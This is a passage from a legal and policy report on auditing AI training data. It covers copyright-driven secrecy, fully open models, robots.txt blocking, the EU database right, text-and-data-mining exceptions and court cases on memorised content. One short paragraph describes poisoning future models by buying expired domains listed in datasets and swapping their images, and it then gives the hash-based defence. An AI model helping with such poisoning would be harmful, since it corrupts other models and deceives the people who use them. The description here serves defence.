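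DeepSeek and Meta fit the copyright explanation fairly well. Both publish their models' weights and describe the models' design, but reveal little about the training data. This is now common. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative requires for an AI system to count as open source.

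Copyright liability explains OpenAI's secrecy about its training data less well, because the company also disclosed nothing that counted about its computing power, which copyright does not cover. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but they also point to the huge differences between companies that face the same law. IBM sells mainly to businesses and advertises its models by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data. For a developer that is confident about its sources, copyright can be a reason to disclose them.

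### Projects that want to publish

Better evidence comes from teams with little commercial reason for secrecy. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) draws on eight interviews with people from seven European projects, most of them publicly funded and committed to releasing as much as they could. The interviewees still hesitated to publish their training data. One said everyone running such a project was asking whether to expose themselves to copyright claims, and could imagine a lawyer unfamiliar with internet law warning a lab against releasing a full dataset.

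The most expensive example is HPLT, a project that spent €6 million cleaning web text and produced 50 terabytes in 200 languages. It is unclear whether the project may share this text with other researchers. One interviewee had hoped that the EU rule letting scientists keep copies to verify their results would also let them share those copies, but lawyers said the rule was too weak for that. If they are right, other teams have to repeat the cleaning, and auditors can't check a model against the exact text it learned from.

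Eight interviews are a small sample, and the authors are campaigning for broader exceptions to copyright, so the study is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But it separates copyright from competition as reasons for withholding data better than the Index can, because these teams wanted to publish and named legal risk as the obstacle. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* the same difficulty among open-source developers more widely, where unclear copyright status makes it risky to share data even within the community.

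There is some second-hand evidence about companies too. Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI, wrote in 2025 that researchers at some companies had specifically named lawsuits as the reason they could not release their work on training data.

### Fully open models

Some developers publish their training data despite the risk of copyright liability. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, releases its OLMo language models with their training data and code. In 2025 it added OLMoTrace, a tool that shows where a model's wording may have come from. OLMoTrace searches an index of the training data, which runs to trillions of words, for passages that match part of a reply word for word. Within seconds, it shows the user the documents that contain the longest and most distinctive matches.

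An auditor can use this tool to check whether a model is reciting a text, or whether its training data contains a false claim or a leaked test question. With a closed model, the auditor would have to infer these things. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the reply, since the same phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the tool misses anything the model has reworded. One of Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees pointed out that to find out whether a model reproduces works whose owners had refused permission, an auditor would also need a database of those works, and no such database exists.

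Most of OLMo's training data is ordinary web text that other people wrote, so the Allen Institute accepts a copyright risk that other developers won't. Some projects try to remove the risk by using only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for free reuse. The French company Pleias trains its models on one such collection, Common Corpus. Two years after Books3 was taken down, EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of similar text from 30 sources.

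These collections are the best material for a dataset audit because an auditor can copy them in full, publish extracts and give colleagues identical files. Nobody can do this with CommonPool, whose links are decaying. But some openly licensed text comes with awkward conditions. The team behind GPT-NL, a Dutch model, left out Wikipedia because its licence requires derivative works to carry the same licence, and nobody knows whether a model counts as one. The team made this choice even though it considered the omission a significant loss of quality and doubted that anyone would have objected.

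Fully open models are less capable than the leading commercial ones. EleutherAI and its partners trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the Common Pile. These performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. Pleias also acknowledges that its models are less capable than proprietary ones. An audit of a fully open model is more thorough than an audit of a leading commercial model, but it covers a model that far fewer people use. It can show how training data shapes models in general, but not whether OpenAI trained on a particular novel.

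### Websites that block crawlers

While developers were closing their datasets, website owners were restricting access to the sources. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 websites that supply three widely used training datasets. Within about a year, websites had fully blocked AI crawlers from more than 5% of the text in C4, one of these datasets, and from more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Most of this predates the larger lawsuits and settlements, so the figures show how quickly the change began rather than the current situation.

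Robots.txt has no standard way to let researchers in while keeping AI companies out. A site can list crawlers by name, but a ban on all crawlers also bans a university's. Many academics don't run their own crawlers and instead use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web that AI developers also use. A publisher that blocks Common Crawl to keep its articles out of commercial models also keeps them out of those academics' data.

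Publishers have started to block archives for the same reason. In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. In January 2026 Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites that barred at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. Most of these belonged to a single American newspaper company, so the count reflects one large owner's decision more than a general trend. Still, an archive may be an auditor's only way to find out what a news page contained when a developer copied it.

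Some researchers obey such restrictions whether or not they legally have to. One project that Drabczyk and Tarkowski studied, a collection of publications on climate change, respects opt-outs to protect its reputation, although its staff believe the law doesn't require this.

Crawling restrictions in robots.txt files give developers another reason not to disclose their training data. Once a developer publishes a list of the sites it crawled, anyone can compare the list with those sites' robots.txt files from the time and see which sites had disallowed crawling.

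### Other reasons for secrecy

Developers can also defend secrecy on grounds of competition, privacy or security. Each of these explains some of the evidence.

Choosing, cleaning and mixing the data is expensive and affects how good a model is, so a competitor could benefit from a detailed description. This would explain why companies are about as secretive about computing power as about their data sources, and why so many withhold the size of their datasets. Knowing the size would help competitors plan but would hardly help a novelist sue for copyright infringement.

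Privacy is a good reason not to publish raw web data, which can contain personal documents such as the passports and résumés in CommonPool. But developers can still disclose the number of words in a dataset or the share that is in French, since neither identifies anyone.

Disclosure also carries a real security risk, at least for lists of links. Someone who knows which links developers will download can buy a website whose registration has expired and replace its images to plant material in future models. In 2023, LAION computed fingerprints of its images so that developers could reject any file that had changed. Publishing fingerprints with the links therefore removes much of the risk while keeping the list public.

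These explanations imply different behavior, so evidence could distinguish them. If developers mainly fear copyright claims, they should be more open about text that is out of copyright than about books and news, even when both are equally valuable to competitors. They should also disclose more after a court rules that training is lawful, or when they get immunity from claims based on what they disclose. If competition is the main reason, none of this should matter much, but developers should become more willing to describe old models that no longer give them an advantage. A developer that cares only about privacy should not object to publishing totals or letting an auditor search the data on a secure server.

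The Index can't test most of these predictions, because it doesn't score disclosure separately for books, news and public-domain text, and it covers only each company's flagship model. Internal emails about why a company removed a source from a paper would be more direct evidence, and lawsuits have begun to reveal some. On present evidence, copyright strongly deters publishing datasets, particularly for universities and nonprofits that would otherwise do so, but it does much less to explain why large companies won't disclose even how much data they used.

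## Does the European database right restrict auditors?

Collections such as Common Corpus avoid most copyright problems, but the European database right may still cover them. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996) created this right because a database costs a lot to build and very little to copy. *Sui generis protection of non-creative databases* (Sganga, 2023) calls it a worldwide novelty and the most disputed part of the Directive.

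### Which databases the right protects

Under the Directive, a database is a collection of independent works, data or other materials that are arranged systematically or methodically and can be accessed individually. An item is independent if it keeps its value when separated from the rest, as a job advertisement does and a single page of a novel mostly doesn't.

The maker must also have invested substantial money, time or effort in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this requirement narrowly in *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2004). The Board organised British horse racing and spent about £4 million a year on its database of races and horses. William Hill, a bookmaker, took some of this information from newspapers and a subscription service and showed it on its betting sites.

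The Court distinguished creating data from obtaining it, which means finding and collecting material that already exists. The Board had itself decided when each race took place and which horses ran, so its spending on those decisions didn't count. Its checks on horses and owners before it entered them in a race didn't count either. On the same day, the Court denied protection to football fixture lists because the leagues that compiled them had also scheduled the matches, as the European Court of Justice's *Press Release Nº 89/04* (2004) explains.

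This distinction between obtaining and creating data puts some of an AI developer's data outside the database right. A developer that crawls the web obtains existing material, but one that uses a model to write synthetic training examples creates them, and it probably also creates the logs of a model's outputs. An auditor who wants those logs still has to deal with trade secrecy, but the database right should matter only if the developer made a separate investment in checking or organising them.

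### What counts as taking

The European database right covers extraction and re-utilisation. Extraction means transferring all or a substantial part of a database's contents to another medium, even temporarily. Re-utilisation means making all or a substantial part available to the public. An auditor who downloads a whole corpus extracts it, and one who then posts the copy online also re-utilises it. Swan Turton's *Database protection narrowed* notes that merely consulting a database is allowed. Makers keep the right even if they put the database online for everyone.

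In *Innoweb* (2013), the Court applied the database right to a search engine for used-car advertisements. Innoweb's service passed its users' searches in real time to a Dutch website with about 200,000 advertisements. Each search returned only a few of them, but users could search the entire database without visiting the site that had paid to build it. The Court held that this was re-utilisation, and close to making a parasitic competing product.

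In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the CJEU added a condition that helps auditors. A database's maker can forbid extraction or re-utilisation only if it endangers the maker's chance of recovering its investment. The Court wanted to balance the maker's interest against that of users and competitors in reaching the information. Melons ran a job search engine that copied advertisements from several sites onto its own server and linked back to the originals. The Court considered this both extraction and re-utilisation, but left the Latvian court to decide whether it endangered the maker's investment.

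After this ruling, a database maker has to prove significant detriment to its investment, or a risk of it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Access to information and competition concerns enter the sui generis rights infringement*. This would be hard to prove against most auditors. An auditor who keeps the copy on a secure server and publishes only statistics doesn't give the maker's customers a substitute for the database. The maker has a better case if it sells access and the auditor got a copy elsewhere to avoid paying.

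A critical audit could also drive away the database maker's customers. But they would leave because of what the auditor found, not because they could get the data from the auditor, so this loss should fall outside the right. The Court didn't settle this point in *CV-Online*. The defendants in its leading cases were commercial businesses, including a bookmaker and several search services, so the outcomes give auditors only indirect guidance.

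### Whose training data qualifies

A corpus assembled from the web can probably qualify for the database right if users can retrieve individual documents from it. Crawling existing pages is investment in obtaining them, removing faulty entries can count as verification, and building an index counts as presentation. The HPLT project would have a good argument because its cleaning of web text was expensive. A file of text fragments that a developer has joined and shuffled for training has a weaker case, because the Court requires some means of retrieving each independent item.

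The maker of a database is whoever took the initiative and the risk of investing, which excludes subcontractors. So if a developer pays a data company to clean a corpus, the developer is probably the maker.

The maker must also be European. The right covers citizens and residents of EU countries, and companies that are formed under an EU country's law and have sufficient links to the Union. Makers elsewhere can get the right only through an agreement, which the Directive's preamble limits to countries that offer comparable protection. LAION in Germany and Pleias in France can therefore qualify, but the Allen Institute can't claim the right for a corpus it made in the United States. A European subsidiary of an American developer would have to show that it took the initiative and the risk itself.

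The European database right is most likely to cover European datasets, but their makers have published many of them for reuse anyway. For instance, LAION released the links and captions in LAION-5B under a Creative Commons licence that also applies to the database right. The secret training data of the large American developers mostly falls outside the right.

But an American corpus may contain a European database. If a crawler copied most of a French job site, an auditor who copies the resulting corpus also copies a substantial part of the site's database. The auditor never visited the site, but the Court held in *William Hill* that extraction doesn't require direct access. Database makers seem to have trouble enforcing the right. The student thesis *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union* (Boiko, 2026) describes enforcement against large-scale automated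 collection as highly uncertain.

Protection lasts until 15 years after the end of the year in which the maker completed the database. If the maker publishes it within that time, a new 15-year period starts at the end of the year of publication. A corpus completed and published in 2022 would therefore be protected until the end of 2037. If the maker instead first published it in 2036, it would be protected until the end of 2051. A substantial new investment, which may include rechecking the contents, gives the resulting version its own term, so a corpus that its maker keeps updating may never become free to copy.

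### Copying a sample and copying everything

Suppose an auditor copies a random 200,000 entries from a protected European corpus of 10 million to check it. No fixed percentage determines whether that is a substantial part. The Court compares the amount copied with the total, here 2%, and considers how much the maker invested in the copied entries.

The second measure can make a small sample substantial. Suppose the maker spent €1 million on the corpus, of which €600,000 paid doctors to verify 200,000 medical entries. An auditor who copied only those entries would take 2% of the corpus, but those entries account for 60% of the investment. A random sample of the same size would contain about 4,000 of the medical entries and represent about 2% of the investment, so it would very probably be insubstantial.

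If the maker has made the corpus available to the public, a lawful user may copy insubstantial parts for any purpose, and a contract term that forbids this is void. An auditor can therefore take the random sample even if the terms of use ban research.

Repeated sampling is riskier because the Directive forbids repeated and systematic extraction of insubstantial parts if it conflicts with normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably prejudices the maker's interests. The European Court of Justice interpreted this ban as covering extractions that together reconstruct the whole database or a substantial part of it. William Hill took data for every race, but it could never have reassembled the Board's database this way.

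An auditor who drew a fresh random 2% every month would have copied about 21.5% of the corpus after a year (1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215), which a court might well consider substantial. Fifty such samples with no overlap would cover the entire corpus. An auditor who rechecked the same 200,000 entries each month would never hold more than 2%.

A sample is enough to estimate how common a problem is, but it can miss rare problems. If only ten entries in the corpus contain abuse images or stolen medical records, a 2% sample has only about an 18% chance of including any (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). To find such entries, the auditor has to search everything, and copying all 10 million entries is clearly extraction of the whole. The auditor then has to rely on permission, an exception, or the argument from *CV-Online* that the copy doesn't endanger the maker's investment. Publishing the copy so that others can check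 the results would weaken this argument, because customers could use it instead of the maker's database.

### The research exception and the role of contracts

The current text of the European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC* (2019) has its own narrow exception for research in Article 9. Member states may let lawful users extract a substantial part of a database for "illustration for teaching or scientific research", provided that users name the source and a non-commercial purpose justifies the extraction.

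Countries may decline to adopt this exception, or may limit it to certain kinds of institution, so a university could be covered while an independent nonprofit was not. An evaluation firm that charges its clients would struggle to show a non-commercial purpose. The exception also applies only to databases that their makers have released to the public, so it gives no access to a developer's private training data. And it permits extraction but not re-utilisation, so a researcher may copy a substantial part of a database but not publish it.

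Contracts can also override the research exception. The Directive voids terms that conflict with a lawful user's right to take insubstantial parts, but it doesn't protect the research exception in this way. EU countries must also adopt separate exceptions for text and data mining, which override the database right where they apply. Article 9 of the Directive also lets countries permit extraction and re-utilisation for an administrative or judicial procedure, which could help a court-appointed expert examine training data.

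In the *Ryanair* case, PR Aviation ran a price-comparison website for cheap flights and took data automatically from Ryanair's site. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. A Dutch court found that Ryanair hadn't shown the substantial investment that the database right requires, and the flight data wasn't original enough for copyright.

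In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the CJEU held that the Directive's limits on contracts apply only to databases that the Directive protects, and left the validity of Ryanair's terms to national law. PR Aviation had argued that the limits should also apply to unprotected databases, since otherwise their owners would have more contractual freedom than owners of protected ones. The court answered that owners of protected databases still have an advantage, because their protection is automatic and doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to a contract.

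If the maker of an American corpus can't claim the European database right, auditors don't get the Directive's guaranteed freedom to take small samples from it. If the corpus's terms of use forbid research, an auditor who accepted them can't rely on the Directive to set them aside.

### Model outputs and benchmarks

A model is probably not a database, although developers train it on one. A weight has no meaning on its own, and users cannot reliably retrieve each training document from the model. Storing a model's answers should therefore not count as extraction from the model.

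But a model may reproduce entries from a protected database in its training data, and the Court interprets extraction broadly. In *Directmedia* (2008), a publisher used a University of Freiburg list of important German poems as a guide for its own collection. It looked at the list on screen and judged each poem separately, leaving some out and adding others. The Court held that this could be extraction even without mechanical copying.

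On this reasoning, an auditor who prompts a model to recite a business directory and saves a large part of it might extract the directory from the model's outputs. Most memorisation audits need far less. An auditor who shows that the model can reproduce 100 entries from a directory of 50,000 has taken 0.2% of it.

Benchmarks, the sets of questions evaluators use to test models, may be protected too. The cost of collecting questions from old exam papers counts towards the required investment, but the cost of writing new ones doesn't, because writing them is creating the contents rather than obtaining them. The investment can be fairly small, since the German courts protected the Freiburg list, which had cost €34,900 to compile. An auditor who runs an entire protected benchmark copies all of it, but most benchmark makers publish their questions for this use.

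In principle, the maker of a benchmark could also use the database right against a developer that trained a model on its questions. After *CV-Online*, though, the maker would have to show a risk to its investment, and a university that gives its benchmark away has little income to lose.

### Data from connected products

Article 43 of the Data Act, which began to apply on 12 September 2025, removes the database right from data "obtained from or generated by a connected product or related service" within the Act's scope (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 43 Data Act*). A connected product, such as a modern car or fitness watch, collects data about its own use or surroundings and can communicate it. A related service is software without which the product would lose one or more of its functions (both definitions are quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2024). The Act also covers virtual assistants when they interact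 with such products.

The Act gives users a right to access data from their products and share it with others, and legislators didn't want manufacturers to block this by claiming a database right. An auditor studying a driver-assistance system could therefore ask car owners to request their data and pass it on.

Article 43 does little to help audits of chatbots. The regulation's preamble, which explains the reasons for the rule, refers to "other machine-generated data", but the article itself mentions only connected products and related services. The logs of a chatbot on a website are machine-generated, but neither they nor web corpora come from a connected product.

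In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed changes to the Data Act, including one that could make this route harder for foreign auditors. It would let manufacturers refuse to disclose trade secrets if they showed a high risk of leaks to entities under the jurisdiction of countries with weaker protection. Such entities include EU-based companies under foreign control, so a manufacturer might refuse disclosure to an evaluation firm with an American parent. In July 2026, Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* still described the changes as proposals.

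### Has the right produced more databases?

The United States has no equivalent right. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a publisher had copied listings from a telephone company's directory. The Supreme Court held that the names and numbers were unprotected facts, that listing them alphabetically wasn't creative, and that the work of collecting them didn't entitle the company to copyright protection. Congress later considered bills to protect databases but didn't pass them, and Boiko notes that the international copyright treaties don't recognise such a right either.

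American auditors are therefore freer to copy collections of facts, although they still have to consider copyright in the individual texts and any contract they have accepted. Kretschmer and colleagues observe that Inside Airbnb, a public-interest project that collects Airbnb listings without permission, appears to rely on US law to do so.

The European right was meant to give Europe databases that it would otherwise lack, which might have included some that auditors could use. In its first evaluation, in 2005, the European Commission found no proof that this had happened. The number of European entries it counted in a large industry directory rose from 3,092 in 1998, when countries were introducing the right, to 4,085 in 2001, then fell to 3,095 in 2004. These counts ignore the size and quality of each database, and they can't show what would have happened without the right. European publishers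 told the Commission that the protection was crucial to their business.

A second evaluation, in 2018, again found no proven effect on the overall production of databases. Derclaye and Husovec's *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0* calls the right a unique policy experiment whose first two decades "do not offer the most encouraging results". But abolishing the right wouldn't necessarily help auditors, because under *Ryanair* website operators could then use contracts to forbid even the small samples that the Directive now lets lawful users take.

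## Do the EU's text-and-data-mining exceptions cover an audit?

An auditor in the EU who wants to copy a whole corpus without permission usually needs a legal exception. The most promising ones are in the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which requires every EU country to permit some copying for text and data mining (TDM). Article 2 defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

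Article 3 permits copying for scientific research, but only by research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as public libraries and museums. Article 4 permits anyone to copy for any kind of mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Both articles create exceptions to copyright's control over reproduction, the database right's control over extraction, and press publishers' newer right to control how online services use their articles.

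| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
| Lawful access to the material | Required | Required |
| Can the rightsholder opt out? | No | Yes |
| Can a contract forbid the mining? | No, a court won't enforce the term | Yes |
| How long the copies may be kept | As long as the research needs them, including to verify results, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |
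| Computer programs | Not included | Included |

A research organisation can be a university or any other body whose main goal is research, or teaching that includes research. It must also work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that an EU country recognises. An organisation doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. A nonprofit evaluator can therefore qualify, but probably not if an AI developer controls it and sees its results first.

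Article 7 makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with Article 3, but it doesn't mention Article 4. A website's terms of use can therefore forbid mining by a company that has accepted them, but not by a university.

Article 3 omits computer programs, which matters to anyone auditing a model that writes code. *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining* (Szkalej, 2025) finds no clear reason for the omission. A university that wants to search a corpus of source code for leaked passwords generally has to use Article 4 and leave out any program whose owner has opted out.

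### Is checking a dataset a form of mining?

Most of the work in a dataset audit fits the definition easily. For example, Hong and colleagues used an automated technique to generate information about text when they ran a detector for personal information over CommonPool's captions. Their manual checks weren't automated, but they could use the same copies. The Budapest Court of Appeal has also read the definition broadly. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, it treated large-scale scraping and indexing of websites as mining under Article 4.

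The case closest to a dataset audit is the photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION. In 2021, LAION downloaded a watermarked preview of one of his pictures from a stock-photo agency's website. LAION's software then compared the picture with its caption to decide whether the two matched well enough to include in the dataset. An auditor might well copy the picture to make the same comparison.

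The Hamburg Regional Court rejected Kneschke's claim in September 2024. It counted the comparison as mining because LAION was looking for correlations between images and text, and as scientific research because a dataset can be a step towards later discoveries even if assembling it discovers nothing. Commercial developers could also use the dataset, but LAION had published it free of charge, and Kneschke hadn't shown that a company controlled LAION and got preferential access to its results. In December 2025 the higher court in Hamburg dismissed the appeal. It held that both the research exception and the general one covered the download, but allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

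A memorisation audit is less obviously mining, because the auditor copies news articles to learn about a model rather than about the articles. But the definition doesn't require the information to be about the copied text. Software that compares a model's output with an original article is analysing text to generate information about whether the two match. Most behaviour audits don't need an exception, because a model's answers to new questions rarely reproduce anybody's work.

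Article 3 also requires the mining to serve scientific research, a term the Directive doesn't define. A study of how often language models memorise news would almost certainly count. A private check of whether one company's chatbot meets a customer's list of requirements might not, even if a university did it. One of Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees said that being a scientific institution hadn't been enough to bring their project under Article 3, "because purpose matters".

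### Three auditors and a million news pages

Suppose a university team, a journalist and a for-profit evaluation firm each want to copy the same million news pages. Anyone can read the pages for free, but the publishers have validly opted out of mining. Each auditor plans to give a language model the opening of every article and have software check whether the model continues it word for word.

The university team can go ahead under Article 3 because opt-outs don't affect that exception. The Directive's preamble treats access to material that is freely available online as lawful, so the team doesn't need a subscription. If the team accepted terms of use that ban mining, a court should not enforce the ban. The team can keep the pages on a secure server to recheck its results later, but Article 3 doesn't permit it to publish the pages.

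The journalist has a good reason for the test, but neither the journalist nor a typical newspaper is a research organisation. Only Article 4 could apply, and the opt-out blocks it for all million pages. German law extends its research exception to individual researchers with no commercial purpose, which might help someone working unpaid but would hardly cover a reporter at a commercial paper. The journalist could ask the publishers for permission, and some would gladly give it because they suspect that developers copied their articles. But a publisher that has just sold its archive to the developer may be less willing.

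The evaluation firm is in the same position as the journalist if it pays profits to its owners. Whether Article 3 applies depends on what kind of organisation makes the copy, so it doesn't matter if the firm asks the same question as the university or has better software. The firm could still work with a university, since the preamble lets research organisations rely on private partners and their tools. But the university would have to run a genuine research project rather than lend its name to the firm's work for a client.

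The opt-out is meant to protect publishers from copying, but it would also keep most outsiders from checking whether developers obey it. Suppose only 400,000 of the million pages carry an opt-out, and the model has memorised 2,000 of those and 3,000 of the others. The university could find all 5,000. The firm could copy only the pages without an opt-out, so it would find at most 3,000, and none of them would show that the developer had ignored an opt-out.

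### What counts as an opt-out

Under Article 4, rightsholders must reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", which for online material means in machine-readable form. The preamble mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions. It is unclear whether an ordinary English sentence in the terms and conditions is enough.

The agency's website in the LAION case had such a sentence, which banned automated programs from accessing or downloading its content. The Hamburg Regional Court tended to think the sentence was machine-readable, since AI systems can understand ordinary language. It didn't have to decide, because LAION could rely on the research exception. According to Mondaq, a court in Amsterdam took the opposite approach and treated an opt-out as a signal to machines instead of a declaration to people. The higher court in Hamburg then decided that the agency's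 sentence had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made its copy.

If an opt-out's validity depends on the technology of the time, the same wording can be ineffective in 2021 and effective in 2026. An auditor checking a developer's compliance needs to know when the developer copied each page, what the site's terms were then, and what crawlers could interpret at the time. Few outsiders could establish all of that without the developer's crawl records.

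Auditors who rely on Article 4 must also check for opt-outs on the works they copy. Drabczyk and Tarkowski found that a site's robots.txt file can conflict with the notice on an individual document, and that some projects checked notices by hand. One interviewee estimated that filtering out works with written opt-outs would use a significant part of the project's entire computing budget. There is also no obvious way to apply an article's opt-out to a copy on another website that lacks the original notice.

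Biga (2026) argues in *The Battle for Data* that the opt-out can work only with clear criteria and standard machine-readable notices. Meta paid for this policy brief and benefits from a rule that lets it use any content that lacks a valid notice. But clear notices would also help auditors, whether or not publishers opt out.

### When lawful access means asking for permission

Article 3's requirement of lawful access is easiest to meet for free web pages. Auditors may also want books, scientific papers or newspaper archives that require a login, and for these the requirement can remove much of the benefit of Article 3. Szkalej calls this a paradox because an exception is supposed to let researchers work without permission, but to use this one they may first have to ask the rightsholder for a subscription.

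The rightsholder can then decide what the subscription includes. It might limit access to Sweden, so that a Dutch partner in the same project has to buy its own subscription. It might let researchers view documents in a browser but not download them, allow only one reader at a time, or cut off an account that requests too many pages. None of these restrictions refers to mining, so Article 7 may not make them unenforceable. But a researcher who gets around them may no longer have lawful access and could lose the exception.

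Even a contract term that bans mining in plain conflict with Article 3 can deter researchers. Article 7 stops a court from enforcing the term but doesn't fine a publisher for including it. A publisher might also choose the law of a country outside Europe to govern the contract, which could preserve the ban. Szkalej cites a 2024 study for the European Commission in which one research organisation said its staff avoided tools for mining large collections because the publisher's standard agreement didn't allow such mining, not because they feared infringing copyright. The researchers obeyed the clause even though it should have no force against mining that Article 3 covers.

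This is one organisation's account, and much of the rest of Szkalej's case is about what publishers could do rather than what they have done. Szkalej also worked on the Commission study. Still, researchers would plausibly give in to a publisher that could cut off their university's subscription, whatever the law says about the contract.

If a technical lock prevents a researcher from using Article 3, EU law requires the country concerned to make sure that the rightsholder provides a way to use the exception. Szkalej doubts that this helps much. The researcher must already have legal access to the work, many obstacles may not count as locks, and a rightsholder might say that researchers can print the documents and scan them. Rightsholders may also protect the security of their networks, which could justify limiting automated downloads.

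Libraries have an easier route. Article 6 of the Directive lets them digitise works in their collections for preservation, and Szkalej argues that they then have lawful access to the digital copies and can mine them for research. A national library could therefore test whether a model has memorised novels in its collection without asking publishers for permission.

Lawful access is a bigger problem for anyone using a pirated collection such as Books3. A European university that repeated the study by Cooper and colleagues with a surviving copy of Books3 would have a weak claim to lawful access, even if it only wanted to find out what Meta's models had learned. It could buy or borrow the 200 books that Cooper and colleagues tested, but could not realistically do the same for all of Books3.

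### Research projects that don't rely on the research exception

Drabczyk and Tarkowski found that many European AI projects follow the stricter rules of Article 4, even though Article 3 is much more generous to public research. The Polish project PLLUM consists entirely of research institutions but chose Article 4 because companies would be allowed to use its models. The German consortium SOOFI started with Article 3 and switched for the same reason.

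According to the study, all but one of the projects relying on the exceptions chose Article 4, but its descriptions of them are more varied. The Slovenian project GAMS relies on Article 3 for web text. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, also assumes that Article 3 covers its training, although it respects opt-outs. So some projects follow Article 4 because they believe they must, while others mainly want to avoid criticism or a legal dispute.

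The main legal worry behind these choices applies less to auditors. A consortium that releases a model for commercial use has to ask whether it is still doing scientific research, while an auditor usually publishes findings rather than a product. But lawyers at an auditor's university may be just as cautious. An auditor that follows Article 4 out of caution loses both the opted-out pages and the explicit right to keep copies for checking its results.

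### Passing the corpus to another auditor

Suppose the university team finds that the model memorised 5,000 pages, the developer disputes the result, and the team wants to give the corpus to a second team to check. Articles 3 and 4 lift only the rights over copying and extraction, so they don't permit the first team to make the corpus available to the public. Sending it to one colleague might not count as doing that, but it usually creates another copy, and the second team needs its own legal basis for that copy.

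Article 3 of the Directive comes close to solving this problem by letting researchers keep copies to verify results, but it doesn't specify who may verify them. For joint research and peer review, the preamble refers to an older exception for non-commercial research, which each EU country may adopt, narrow or ignore. French and Polish teams working on the same audit may therefore have different rights to exchange the same file.

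Germany has a clearer rule in section 60d of its copyright act. Researchers with no commercial purpose may share their copies with a limited group of people for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the research. They must end this access when the work is done. A German university could let a second auditor examine its million pages, but it couldn't post them online for anyone to examine. If the second auditor works abroad, any copy made there must also comply with that country's law.

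The second team could instead collect the pages again, as Article 3 lets any research organisation do. But publishers edit and delete pages, so the two copies would differ. If the first team shared a list of addresses with a fingerprint of each page, the second team could at least see which pages had changed. The first team could also run the second team's software on its own server and send back only the results. This avoids handing over the text, but the second team has to trust the people whose work it is checking.

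Drabczyk and Tarkowski propose making such checks easier by giving researchers a statutory right to share data for scientific research and protecting those who act in good faith from copyright claims. Their interviewees wanted a rule, which no contract could waive, that would let researchers share training datasets across borders and host them securely for verification, peer review and bias testing.

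A right limited to these purposes would help auditors a lot and would be fairly easy to defend, because recipients would be checking a result, not acquiring a free archive. Some interviewees also wanted to republish non-commercial web content as open datasets. Rightsholders have better reasons to resist this, since nobody could control how people used such a dataset after downloading it.

### Memorised lyrics as copies inside a model

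Verfassungsblog (2025) divides the copyright dispute over AI into training, the model itself and its output. If a model contains copies of protected works, an auditor who stores its weights is also copying those works.

The Regional Court of Munich decided in November 2025 that a model can contain such copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that their weights therefore contained reproductions. It considered it irrelevant that the weights stored the lyrics only as numbers that made certain words more likely, because the models could still produce the lyrics. The judgment wasn't final.

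The court accepted that the mining exceptions can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble training data. But it held that the exceptions don't cover lyrics memorised in the finished model, because storing a whole text is not the same as extracting information from it.

This reasoning could make downloading a model risky for an auditor. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce much of the first Harry Potter novel, so by the Munich court's logic, anyone who stores its weights in Germany may also be storing a copy of that text. Even if the developer's copy did not serve mining, a university would have a good argument that its own does, because it copies the weights to analyse them, whereas the developer ended up with the text inside its product.

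Lawful access is harder to establish. Meta lets people download the weights, but it can't give them permission to copy a novel it has no rights in. Szkalej raises the same problem with subscription services, which may count as unlawful sources if they haven't cleared the rights to everything they offer, even when they acted in good faith. Combining the two rules could make a model harder to audit the more it had memorised, which would be an odd result. An auditor who only queries the model avoids the problem, because the weights never leave the developer's servers.

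### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice hasn't yet decided whether the mining exceptions cover AI training. Its first chance to do so is *Like Company v Google*, a case from Hungary. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, published a non-binding opinion in the case on 3 November 2026.

Like Company runs Hungarian news websites. One of its articles reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and an unknown user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the answer described a special pool, including its measurements, that the article never mentioned. Like Company sued over such answers and alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles.

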